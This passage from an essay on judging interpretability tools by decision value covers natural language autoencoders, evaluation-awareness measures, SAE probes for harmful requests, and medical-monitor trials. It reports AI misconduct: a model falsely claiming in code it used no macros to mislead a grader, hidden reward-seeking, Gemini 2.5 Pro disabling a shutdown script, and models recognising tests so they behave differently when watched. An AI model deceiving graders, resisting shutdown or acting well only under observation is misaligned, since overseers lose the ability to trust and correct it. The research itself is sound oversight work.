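FVE = 1 − (reconstruction loss ÷ loss from always guessing the average activation)

An FVE of 0 means the NLA does no better than guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction. If guessing the average gives a loss of 50 and the NLA's loss is 15, its FVE is 0.7. FVE rose from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8 as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

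### What reconstruction leaves unchecked

The reconstruction loss does not require a description to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a sentence can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Similarly, the nickname "Tiny" can identify a very tall man to everyone who knows him.

An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows how large the gap can be. The researchers trained two NLAs on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They prepared one with Claude's ordinary guesses and the other with guesses Claude was told to make false. After the main stage of training, the first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, but a judge model found only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's. The first NLA's share had fallen from 21% during the main stage. One possible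 explanation for the similar FVEs is that both NLAs usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, and those words may be enough to rebuild much of the activation.

The experiment used an old, small model and a fifth of the usual training data. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was more truthful, although its FVE was only 0.61. About 64% of its claims about a text's themes were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% about details.

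*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found the same mixture of useful and invented content in four larger NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support more than three-quarters of each NLA's claims. But a separate model that saw only the NLAs' descriptions could still correctly answer 79% to 86% of classification questions about the text, such as its topic and tense. The researchers checked the claims only against the text, so some of the unsupported ones may still reflect what the model being explained was computing.

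Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims stayed flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They slowed this growth with a different training signal that kept much of the gain in usefulness, so developers may be able to reduce the problem.

### From a reading to a cause

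An NLA can still be useful if researchers treat its descriptions as leads. The clearest published example comes from the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in other languages. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt had reached the word "vodka", the most obvious hint of a Russian speaker. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

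They then examined five transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. The descriptions consistently named the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote anything in it. They hardly ever named other foreign languages, so the NLA was not just naming languages at random.

The readings alone did not identify the cause. The researchers had to work out what kind of training could make a model jump to such conclusions about its users before they found the mismatched prompts and answers in the data. The readings therefore led to a problem that developers can fix by correcting the data. However, the researchers did not have a second team study the same transcripts without the NLA.

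In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to use a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. An overseer who saw only the transcript might suspect that the model had deliberately misreported the tool's result.

The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on its own answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. The researchers checked this account with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graphs also showed the model computing 491 in advance and giving it more weight than the tool's result. This supports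 the explanation of where the answer came from, but the conclusion about deception still depends on the NLA.

In a third case, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a coding task without macros, which are reusable shortcuts. It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. Anyone who read the code could have found the false declaration. The NLA's output also suggested a motive, describing the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task.

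Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of hidden reasoning in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA descriptions did. The researchers changed the reward for even numbers in those descriptions to a penalty and used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activations at a single token. Odd answers became much more common, and a random change had less effect.

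This is stronger evidence than a description that only sounds right, because changing what the description referred to also changed the model's behaviour. But small changes to the prompt altered that behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. They also chose their case studies partly to introduce the method, so the cases do not show how often NLA readings mislead investigators. NLAs have also helped AI agents in an auditing game, where the researchers could count failures as well as successes.

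### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

The argument for looking inside models is strongest when their outputs contain no trace of the problem, as may happen with evaluation awareness. One Anthropic safety test measures whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that the engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model recognised the test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real situation.

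To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated an NLA description for every token. A second model judged whether each description showed awareness of a test. If any of the 50 did, the researchers counted the whole transcript as showing awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the second model on 97%.

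They applied the measure to seven alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and nine capability evaluations. Awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16. On seven of those 10, the model did not mention being tested in any transcript. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the research, gives awareness rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

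The 5% threshold came from a small comparison with 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude to write code. The NLA flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 14%, so a score just above 5% means little. The results for destructive coding and SWE-bench Verified are harder to dismiss, especially given the very low rate on Claude.ai.

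Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers made changes that should raise or lower that belief and checked whether the NLA measure rose or fell with it. One method was steering, which adds numbers to a model's activations to push them in a chosen direction. The direction was the difference between activations from a prompt that announced a test and those from a similar prompt that did not. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness of being tested raised the NLA measure and steering away lowered it, even on tests where the model never said it suspected anything.

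They also asked Claude to make the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic. For example, it turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in a laboratory and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Each of these checks has a limitation. Steering shows that the NLA can detect a signal inserted into the model, but the model may not hold the same belief without steering. Rewriting a prompt changes its wording as well as any belief the model has about it, so the NLA could be responding to wording that looks like a test. The researchers designed their judge to ignore descriptions that only mentioned a task's format, which reduces this problem but cannot rule it out. Together, the checks make it likely that the measure tracks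 something related to awareness, but they don't show how much awareness a given score represents.

The researchers acknowledge that the rule for combining tokens also affects the rates. With 50 tokens sampled at random from each transcript, if the NLA and judge together wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. If real signs of awareness appeared at only 1% of tokens, the sample would miss them in about 60% of transcripts. The NLA measure may have missed awareness in this way in the blackmail test, where it was lower than the rate at which the model openly stated its suspicions. Even tokens right next to such a statement produced descriptions with no sign of awareness. Overseers therefore cannot treat a low score as proof that a model did not recognise a test.

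Overseers could more simply ask the model afterwards whether it thought the conversation was a test. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the question might lead the model to notice clues it had missed, and that a deceptive model might lie. They suggest that an NLA is less exposed to both problems because it receives one activation at a time and its training rewards it for describing that activation fully. They acknowledge, however, that a verbaliser could infer things that the activation does not contain, or fail to put something important into words. A model with a planted backdoor, for instance, may be unable to describe its own trigger.

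Anthropic's researchers try to confirm NLA readings by other methods before fully trusting them. They could do this for the language-switching problem, but they have no record of what a model believed during a test. The readings that add the most to what the outputs show are therefore among the hardest to confirm. Developers can still use the awareness measure to compare two versions of a test and keep the one the model seems less likely to recognise as a test.

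## The case for judging each tool by the decision it serves

People who hold the third position expect most interpretability tools to be like the evaluation-awareness measure, helpful for some decisions and useless or even harmful for others. They want someone to measure how much a tool improves a particular decision, rather than adopt it because it produced an impressive insight or reject it because the pulmonary artery catheter failed.

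Two recent papers assess interpretability by its effect on decisions. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) counts a decision as a result of interpretability only if people would not have made it otherwise. *ObserverBench* (2026), a set of tests for tools that estimate what is happening inside a model, sets in advance what the tool may read, which actions are available and the penalty for each kind of error. It reports the accuracy of a tool's predictions separately from the quality of the decisions, because an accurate probe may only recover information already visible in the prompt or output.

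### Sparse autoencoders on a practical task

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind adopted this approach after disappointing work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mainly by how accurately they could rebuild an activation from a small number of features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they learned little this way. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and nobody knew whether a slightly smaller error made an SAE more useful for any practical task.

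The team therefore tried SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful user requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in 2025. They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model, as it read 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to get round a model's safety training. Some of the harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as its word count. The researchers then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that had not appeared in training.

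A linear probe, the simplest kind of probe, scored 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means that it ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier that used the best single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. The researchers had expected SAEs to do well on these prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

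Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAEs' reconstructed activations, and it scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than with the original activations. This suggests that the SAEs had lost some of the information the task needed.

SAEs were more useful for finding faults in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it separated them because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, achieved similar results without SAEs. In an informal post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being misled several times by promising SAE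 results that disappeared once they found a strong, simpler method for comparison.

The DeepMind team cut back its research on SAEs but kept using them to explore unexplained behaviour. Smith and colleagues warn against reading too much into one task, since SAEs might suit others, and they find it hard to tell which flaws future SAEs could fix. Their main comparison was also between different ways of reading activations, so it does not show whether the linear probe would beat a language model that read the prompt. Still, a general verdict on interpretability would have been wrong about at least one tool, because one was nearly perfect on this task and another, using activations from the same model, was clearly worse.

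### The pragmatic programme

Nanda and colleagues now recommend that researchers choose a research goal that matters for the safety of future AI and then find a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that measures progress towards it. For example, to prepare for finding hidden goals in future models, researchers can plant a goal in a current one and see whether colleagues can discover it. Nanda and colleagues also recommend starting with the simplest methods, including those that don't use the model's internals.

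The team followed this advice when it studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being turned off. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script when it learned, partway through a series of maths problems, that it would shut down before finishing them. It did so even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's visible reasoning and found that it was confused, because it could not both complete the problems and shut down. An overseer might otherwise have suspected a drive for self-preservation. When the researchers told the model that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. Internal analysis would have taken a lot of work and could have added little. The explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

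Simple methods that use a model's internals can also succeed where reading its outputs fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. They found this direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better, though researchers had put far more effort into them. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour directly, but they doubt that this happened.

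Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Nanda and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the real goal, and to change the task when they find one. This makes the programme's evidence less objective than promised, because someone still has to judge whether a task resembles the problem that matters.

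### The reply from researchers who want full understanding

Other researchers still hope to work out completely how neural networks compute their outputs. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue. He compares full understanding to using a proper debugger, which lets the programmer watch the program run and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects full understanding to help most when a model's behaviour fits more than one explanation, such as when it might be scheming. He also worries that a safety method nobody understands could stop working without warning when models change.

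Gao disagrees that this research lacks ways to measure progress. For instance, researchers can test whether a circuit explains a behaviour by disabling the rest of the model and checking whether the behaviour survives. A 2022 study needed more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between tokens), each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao and his coworkers have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in new models that they had trained to be easier to interpret. Gao also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the field's strictest measures.

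Nanda and colleagues think people should judge this work by what it achieves on practical tasks, though they do not want it to stop. One commenter on their post objected that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries, giving Newton's and Darwin's theories as examples. Nanda's team accepts that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it, but expects researchers to do too much of it anyway because they enjoy it. The Sonnet 4.5 result gives the commenter some support, because it began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards believing it was in real use. Lindsey finds practical tasks more helpful for confirming discoveries than for making them.

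A commenter on Gao's essay objected that no person could hold enough detail about a large model to be certain that nothing hidden invalidates an answer. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settle for answers that are more reliable but not certain. Another reader shared Amodei's worry that models may learn to hide their flaws from the tools used to correct them, and argued that a deeper understanding might let developers fix the underlying problem instead.

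Barez and colleagues rate pragmatic methods as quicker to have an impact and easier to apply to large models, and ambitious methods as more robust to deception. They do not recommend either for every purpose. They advise anyone planning a large investment in interpretability to first estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the money.

Much of this disagreement is about what researchers should study. A research programme can deserve support for what it might discover in ten years, even if its tools cannot yet improve any release decisions. But an overseer deciding this month whether to release a model needs to know what the tools can do now.

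### Defining decision value

Decision theory offers a precise definition of what a reading is worth. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply it to explanations of AI models. It compares the best result an overseer can expect with the reading to the best she can expect without it:

decision value = average over readings of (best expected result given the reading) − best expected result without a reading

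In symbols:

V = E_r [ max_a E( u(a, s) | r ) ] − max_a E( u(a, s) )

Here r is the reading, a is the action the overseer takes, s is the true state of the model (such as safe or unsafe), and u(a, s) is how good the result is when she takes that action in that state. E is an average weighted by probability, and max_a means she takes the action with the best expected result. If she already has transcripts and test results, both halves of the formula should assume she uses them.

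A tool's decision value is never negative for an overseer who interprets its readings correctly, because she can always ignore them. The value is zero if the same action is best whatever the reading.

### An informative tool that makes decisions worse

Suppose an overseer has to judge 1,000 models. She knows that 50 of them are unsafe but not which ones. She loses 99 units for releasing an unsafe model and 1 unit for withholding a safe one. She should release a model only if its risk of being unsafe is below 1%, because at 1% the expected loss from releasing it (0.01 × 99) equals the expected loss from withholding it (0.99 × 1). Without further information, each model has a 5% risk, so she withholds them all and loses 950 units, one for each safe model.

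She then acquires a tool that flags 30% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. On average, it flags 15 unsafe and 47.5 safe models. The other 35 unsafe and 902.5 safe models get a clean reading, so the risk after a clean reading is:

35 ÷ (35 + 902.5) ≈ 3.7%

After a flag, the risk is 15 ÷ 62.5 = 24%. Either reading changes her risk estimate but leaves it above 1%. She should still withhold every model, so the tool has no decision value.

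Now suppose she believes that the tool catches 90% of unsafe models, perhaps because it did so in tests on models with planted flaws. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures how much tools help an AI agent predict a model's behaviour, warns that benefits found with planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. At a 90% catch rate, only five unsafe models would get a clean reading, and the chance that a model with a clean reading was unsafe would be 5 ÷ 907.5, or about 0.55%. She therefore releases every model with a clean reading, including 35 that are actually unsafe.

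| Situation | Unsafe models released | Safe models withheld | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Tool catches 30%, and she knows it | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Tool catches 30%, but she believes it catches 90% | 35 | 47.5 | about 3,513 |
| Tool catches 90%, and she knows it | 5 | 47.5 | about 543 |

Her mistaken belief makes the loss nearly four times as large as it was without the tool. A tool that actually caught 90% of unsafe models would have reduced the loss by about 407. If the tool still flagged 5% of safe models, it would have to catch about 82% of unsafe ones for releasing models with clean readings to cause no more loss than withholding every model. At that detection rate, a model with a clean reading has exactly a 1% chance of being unsafe.

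The tool that catches 30% could still help with other decisions, such as which models to investigate closely. Suppose the overseer's staff have time for about 62. If they investigate the models that the tool flags, they can expect about 15 to be unsafe, compared with three if they choose at random.

Whether the tool helps also depends on how much is lost from each kind of mistake. If releasing an unsafe model meant a loss of 9 units instead of 99, release would be right whenever the risk was below 10%. The overseer would then release every model without the tool and lose 450 units, but with it she would withhold the flagged models and lose about 363. The tool improves release decisions when the highest risk she will accept is between 3.7% and 24%, because outside that range she should take the same action on either reading. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation across the whole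 range of possible thresholds when overseers disagree about the losses.

### Theoretic, human-complementary and behavioural value

A tool can fail to improve decisions because there is little to gain, because people already have the information it provides, or because they use it badly. Guo and colleagues define three quantities that help distinguish these cases.

The theoretic value is how much better an ideal reasoner would do with all the available data than with only the overall odds, such as 50 unsafe models in 1,000. It is the most anyone could gain from using those data well, so if it is small, even a perfect explanation of the data could not help much. Researchers can calculate it before they build or test an explanation, because it does not depend on the explanation.

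The human-complementary value is the part of this potential that people have not already captured. To estimate it, researchers record the decisions people make without the explanation and calculate how well an ideal reasoner could do knowing only those decisions. They subtract this from how well the same reasoner could do with all the data.

The behavioural value of an explanation is how much people's actual results change when they receive it. Researchers can measure this by randomly choosing who receives the explanation. The value can be negative, as it is for the overseer who overestimates her tool and loses about 2,563 units more than she would have without it.

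Guo and colleagues illustrate the theoretic and human-complementary values with the decision whether to perform an invasive biopsy on a patient who may have heart disease. A biopsy scored 1 if the patient was ill and 0 if not, and leaving the patient alone scored 0.5. Using chest X-rays and other hospital data, they estimated a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score from knowing only the overall odds. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the decisions made without an explanation had captured almost none of the possible gain. The researchers had no record of doctors making this choice, so they derived these decisions by applying rules to radiologists' reports. Better use of the data could therefore help, but the four kinds of explanation they examined contained little of the missing information, so they could help a doctor only by making the X-ray easier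 to use.

### When an explanation adds no information

Many explanations contain nothing that an ideal reasoner did not already have. If a reviewer has ten test scores, their average tells her nothing new, because she could have calculated it herself. Guo and colleagues prove the same for any explanation that a fixed procedure computes from a model's input and output. Anyone who knows the input, the output and the procedure also knows what the explanation will be. The explanation therefore cannot change an ideal reasoner's estimate of the true state:

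P(state | input, output, explanation) = P(state | input, output)

Since her estimate stays the same, her best action does too. The formal proof uses a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal cannot make it more valuable for any decision.

An explanation can still help real people by saving them effort or drawing attention to something they would have missed, just as a reviewer may find an average easier to use than ten separate scores. But if people already have the input and output, the explanation can only help them use that information.

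The proof does not apply if the explanation uses data that the overseer lacks. Many overseers see only a model's transcripts, and two models can produce the same text from different activations. A tool that reads those activations could distinguish a sound model from a flawed one when even an ideal reader of the transcripts could not. The proof would apply again to an ideal reasoner with a complete copy of the model, because she could calculate the activations from the input, but no human overseer could do this unaided.

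The exception means only that internal readings could add information. Whether a tool adds anything to a transcript is a question for experiments.

### A test with toxic comments

Guo and colleagues also applied their method to a simple model audit. They trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. For each test case, they randomly chose one of the two to continue a piece of text. A judge then had to decide whether that model's training data had been toxic. The judge always saw the original text and the continuation, and in some conditions also saw descriptions of one to five SAE features.

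A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human judge. Its accuracy did not change with one feature, but rose by 0.02 with three and by 0.04 with five (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.05), or four more correct answers per hundred. Accuracy kept rising after three features although the information available in them did not, so the judge had not been using all of it. Guo and colleagues suggest that training could help a judge use more.

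This measured improvement on a stated task meets the third position's standard, but it is modest evidence about human overseers. Qwen3-14B also wrote the feature descriptions, and people might find them harder to use. Only judges given features were told to act as security analysts, though this probably had little effect, because the judge with one feature received the same instructions and did no better. The score also counted every mistake equally. In a release decision, four more correct answers in a hundred could still leave an overseer worse off if the features prevented many false alarms but caused her to miss a few more unsafe models.

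## Why some medical monitors improved outcomes and others did not

The case for caution relies heavily on the pulmonary artery catheter, which may not be representative of other monitors. Researchers have also run randomised trials of an implanted heart sensor, continuous fetal monitoring, brain pressure monitoring and pulse oximetry. The sensor kept some patients out of hospital. Fetal monitoring prevented seizures in newborns but led to more caesareans, and the other two had no clear effect on the outcomes that mattered most. Four devices are too few to estimate how often monitors succeed, but comparing them suggests what a monitor needs to help.

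### The same pressure, measured at home

The implanted sensor, a small wireless device left in place permanently, measures pressure in the same artery as the catheter. Patients with long-term heart failure take a reading at home each day and send it to their clinic. These patients are usually hospitalized because of fluid buildup, and the pressure starts to rise days or weeks before they feel worse. A doctor who sees the rise can adjust their drugs before they need to be admitted.

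Abraham, Adamson and colleagues (2011), in *Wireless pulmonary artery haemodynamic monitoring in chronic heart failure*, tested this idea in a trial called CHAMPION. They implanted the sensor in 550 patients at 64 US centres, then chose at random whose readings the doctors could see. Every patient took daily readings, so none knew which group they were in. When doctors could see the readings, the protocol called for lowering high pressures with diuretics, which remove fluid, or with other heart drugs. For the remaining patients, doctors adjusted drugs according to signs and symptoms.

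Over six months, the 270 patients whose doctors could see the readings had 84 hospital admissions for heart failure, and the other 280 had 120. The admission rate was 28% lower in the first group (95% confidence interval 15% to 40%). Both groups had the implant, so the difference must come from what doctors did with the readings.

The result is weaker because the sensor's maker funded the trial and managed its data, and because doctors knew whose readings they could see. Doctors help decide who is admitted to hospital, so a doctor who saw a normal reading might have kept a patient at home whom she would otherwise have admitted. A committee that did not know which group each patient was in judged which admissions were due to heart failure, but it could not correct for admissions that never happened. Admissions for other reasons were almost equal in the two groups (146 and 143), so doctors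 probably weren't attributing heart failure admissions to other causes.

Later trials were less clear. Lindenfeld, Zile and colleagues (2021), in *Haemodynamic-Guided Management of Heart Failure (GUIDE-HF)*, randomised 1,000 patients with a wider range of symptoms and counted deaths and urgent hospital visits as well as admissions. There were 253 such events with visible readings and 289 without. The rate was 12% lower with visible readings, but the confidence interval ran from 26% lower to 5% higher. In a planned analysis of events before the COVID-19 pandemic, the rate was 19% lower. During the pandemic, events in the comparison group became less common and the difference disappeared. The pre-pandemic figure may be a better guide to ordinary times, but the contrast between the two periods could be due to chance.

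The third trial, MONITOR-HF, compared the sensor with standard care in 348 Dutch patients. Patients with the sensor rated their quality of life about 7 points higher on a standard questionnaire after a year than patients without it, and had fewer admissions for heart failure (Brugts, Radhoe and colleagues, 2023, *Remote haemodynamic monitoring of pulmonary artery pressures*). The patients with the sensor knew they had it, which may have affected their answers.

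Taken together, the trials make it likely that the sensor prevents some admissions, but they are weaker evidence about deaths. An older implanted pressure monitor did not meet the main goal of the COMPASS-HF trial, according to *Invasive Devices and Sensors for Remote Care of Heart Failure Patients*. Measuring this pressure did not help patients in intensive care, but it seems to have helped patients at home. The catheter trials therefore show only that the reading did not help those patients with the treatments their doctors had, not that it is useless.

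### When the response to a warning is drastic

Continuous electronic fetal monitoring records a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions throughout labour. It is meant to identify babies who are short of oxygen so that doctors can deliver them quickly. Hospitals adopted it widely in the 1970s. The usual alternative is for a midwife or doctor to listen to the heartbeat at intervals.

*Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues, 2017) combined 12 trials that compared continuous monitoring with intermittent listening to the baby's heartbeat in more than 33,000 women. Continuous monitoring halved the risk of seizures in newborns (95% confidence interval for the reduction 20% to 69%). About one baby in 300 died during or shortly after labour. The death rate was 14% lower with continuous monitoring, but the confidence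 interval ran from 41% lower to 23% higher. Caesareans were 63% more common with continuous monitoring.

The trade-off depends on how common seizures and caesareans already are. If three babies in 1,000 would otherwise have a seizure, doctors have to monitor 667 women to prevent one seizure. In the trials, 3.6% of women whose carers listened at intervals had a caesarean. At that rate, monitoring 667 women would lead to 15 extra caesareans. If the rate were 15%, which is closer to modern practice, it would lead to 61. Nobody knows how much lasting harm the prevented seizures would have done. The monitor did not reduce cerebral palsy, but most cases begin before labour, so no monitor used in labour could prevent them.

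Alfirevic and colleagues rate the evidence on caesareans as low quality, mainly because the trials differed so much from one another. But they found an increase in caesareans in the better trials too, and it has a plausible cause. *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* explains that a normal trace is a very good sign that the baby has enough oxygen, while most unusual traces are poor evidence of a lack of oxygen. The monitor therefore produces many doubtful warnings, and doctors often regard an emergency caesarean as the only safe response.

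Some researchers think monitoring has a benefit that the overall death rate does not show. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* cites a pooled analysis of deaths attributed to lack of oxygen during labour, the kind that monitoring is meant to prevent. The odds of such a death were 58% lower with continuous monitoring, but the confidence interval ran from 2% to 83%, so the true reduction could be tiny or very large. The result also depends on a judgment about which deaths had that cause, and a doctor who has seen the monitor's trace may judge differently from one who has not.

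### A trial that compared two treatment plans

After a severe head injury, the brain can swell, and the rising pressure inside the skull can kill the patient. Doctors can measure this pressure directly with a probe in the skull. The BEST-TRIP trial tested whether this improved outcomes in 324 patients in Bolivia and Ecuador. In one group, doctors used the probe and aimed to keep the pressure at or below 20 millimetres of mercury. In the other, they relied on physical examinations and repeated CT scans.

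The investigators combined survival, consciousness and later functioning into one score and found no difference between the groups. *Does intracranial pressure management hurt more than it helps* reports that the patients with a probe needed fewer treatments aimed at the brain. The readings may therefore have spared some patients unnecessary treatment, even though the patients recovered no better.

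BEST-TRIP compared two ways of deciding when to give the same treatments. Both groups received treatment in planned steps to lower pressure inside the skull, and surgeons removed part of the skull in 30% of patients in each group. *Decompressive craniectomy following traumatic brain injury* argues that BEST-TRIP was not a trial of the monitor, although people often describe it as one.

No treatment plan existed for patients without a probe, so the investigators also had to write one, based on their own experience of treating head injuries without monitors. *Benefits of protocolization in improving neurotrauma care* raises the possibility that working with the monitoring plan also changed how doctors treated patients without a probe. If so, these patients may have received better care than they would have outside the trial, which would make any benefit from the probe harder to detect.

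The available treatments may also keep monitoring from improving outcomes. In the commentary *Intracranial Pressure Monitoring in Traumatic Brain Injury*, Jha (2023) accepts that high pressure causes harm but describes the treatments for it as nonspecific, with serious side effects. A correct reading could lead a doctor to give a treatment that does as much damage as the pressure would have done.

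### Pulse oximetry and the problem of rare deaths

A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin, usually at a fingertip, to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Anaesthetists use it to notice when a patient's oxygen falls during or after surgery. In the largest trial, researchers in Denmark randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without an oximeter. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviews this trial and four smaller ones.

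Staff diagnosed low oxygen in 7.9% of the patients with an oximeter and 0.4% of those without one. Much of that gap came from better detection, since staff without an oximeter had to rely on observation and blood tests. In a smaller trial, every patient had an oximeter, but staff could see the readings for only half of them. In the recovery room, low oxygen was 1.5 to 3 times as common among patients whose readings were hidden, so staff who saw the readings also prevented or corrected some of it.

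The readings also changed treatment in the Danish trial. 13.3% of patients with an oximeter left the recovery room with an order for extra oxygen, compared with 3.5% of the others. But 10% of the monitored patients had a complication after surgery and 1.1% died in hospital, compared with 9.4% and 1.0% of the others. Fewer monitored patients showed signs during surgery that the heart muscle was short of blood (12, compared with 26), but the monitored group did not have fewer heart complications afterwards.

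Blood oxygen was a surrogate outcome here, an easily measured result used in place of the one that matters. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that raising a patient's oxygen from marginal to satisfactory probably makes little difference to recovery. Yet 80% of the anaesthetists felt more secure with an oximeter, and 18% thought it had helped them avoid a serious event.

The trial could not rule out that the anaesthetists were right, although these figures alone look like a clear case of misplaced confidence. The rarer an outcome is, the less likely a trial is to detect a real effect on it. The Danish trial had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%, so it is unlikely to have missed a large general benefit. But it could have missed an effect on deaths caused partly by the anaesthetic. The investigators identified only seven possible cases, three with an oximeter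 and four without. If oximeters prevented half of such deaths, a trial of this size would produce about four deaths without oximeters and two with them, and chance alone often produces a difference like that.

One of the Danish investigators estimated at a meeting that a trial would need about 500,000 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting a 25% reduction in heart attacks, and more than a million to have the same chance of detecting a 25% reduction in deaths to which the anaesthetic contributed (Cooper, 1992, *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*). Alfirevic and colleagues calculate that a trial of fetal monitoring would also have to be very large, with more than 50,000 women randomised to test whether it prevents one death in every 1,000 births.

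When trials are too small to show whether a monitor helps, experts may try to judge from past accidents instead. Reviewers of US insurance claims thought that better monitoring would have prevented 72% of the breathing-related injuries they examined. But Cooper describes two studies that give reason to doubt such judgments. In one, reviewers often disagreed about whether a monitor would have prevented a particular injury. In the other, researchers took 21 real cases and changed the outcome in each, making a temporary injury permanent or a permanent one temporary. The 112 reviewers were much more likely to call the care inappropriate when they read that the injury was permanent. An overseer who looks back at an AI failure and concludes that an interpretability tool would have caught it could be making the same kind of error.

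Anaesthetists still use the pulse oximeter. *Pulse Oximetry*, a recent review, calls it a standard of care and credits it with reducing deaths. It may well reduce deaths, although no randomised trial has shown that it does. An oximeter is cheap and almost harmless, so doctors need much less evidence to justify using one than to justify putting a catheter in the heart.

### What separates the monitors that helped

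Five conditions account for most of these results. The reading must be accurate, and its user must understand it. There must be an action that works and a rule for when to take it. Existing care must also leave room for improvement. The implanted sensor came closest to meeting all five.

People most often credit the sensor's success to the rule for responding to its readings. CHAMPION's doctors had instructions to lower high pressures, whereas PAC-Man's doctors could respond to the catheter's readings however they liked. But doctors in the FACTT catheter trial and in BEST-TRIP also followed explicit rules, and neither trial found better outcomes, so a rule alone isn't enough. A rule does make a disappointing result easier to interpret, because nobody can blame it on doctors who ignored the readings.

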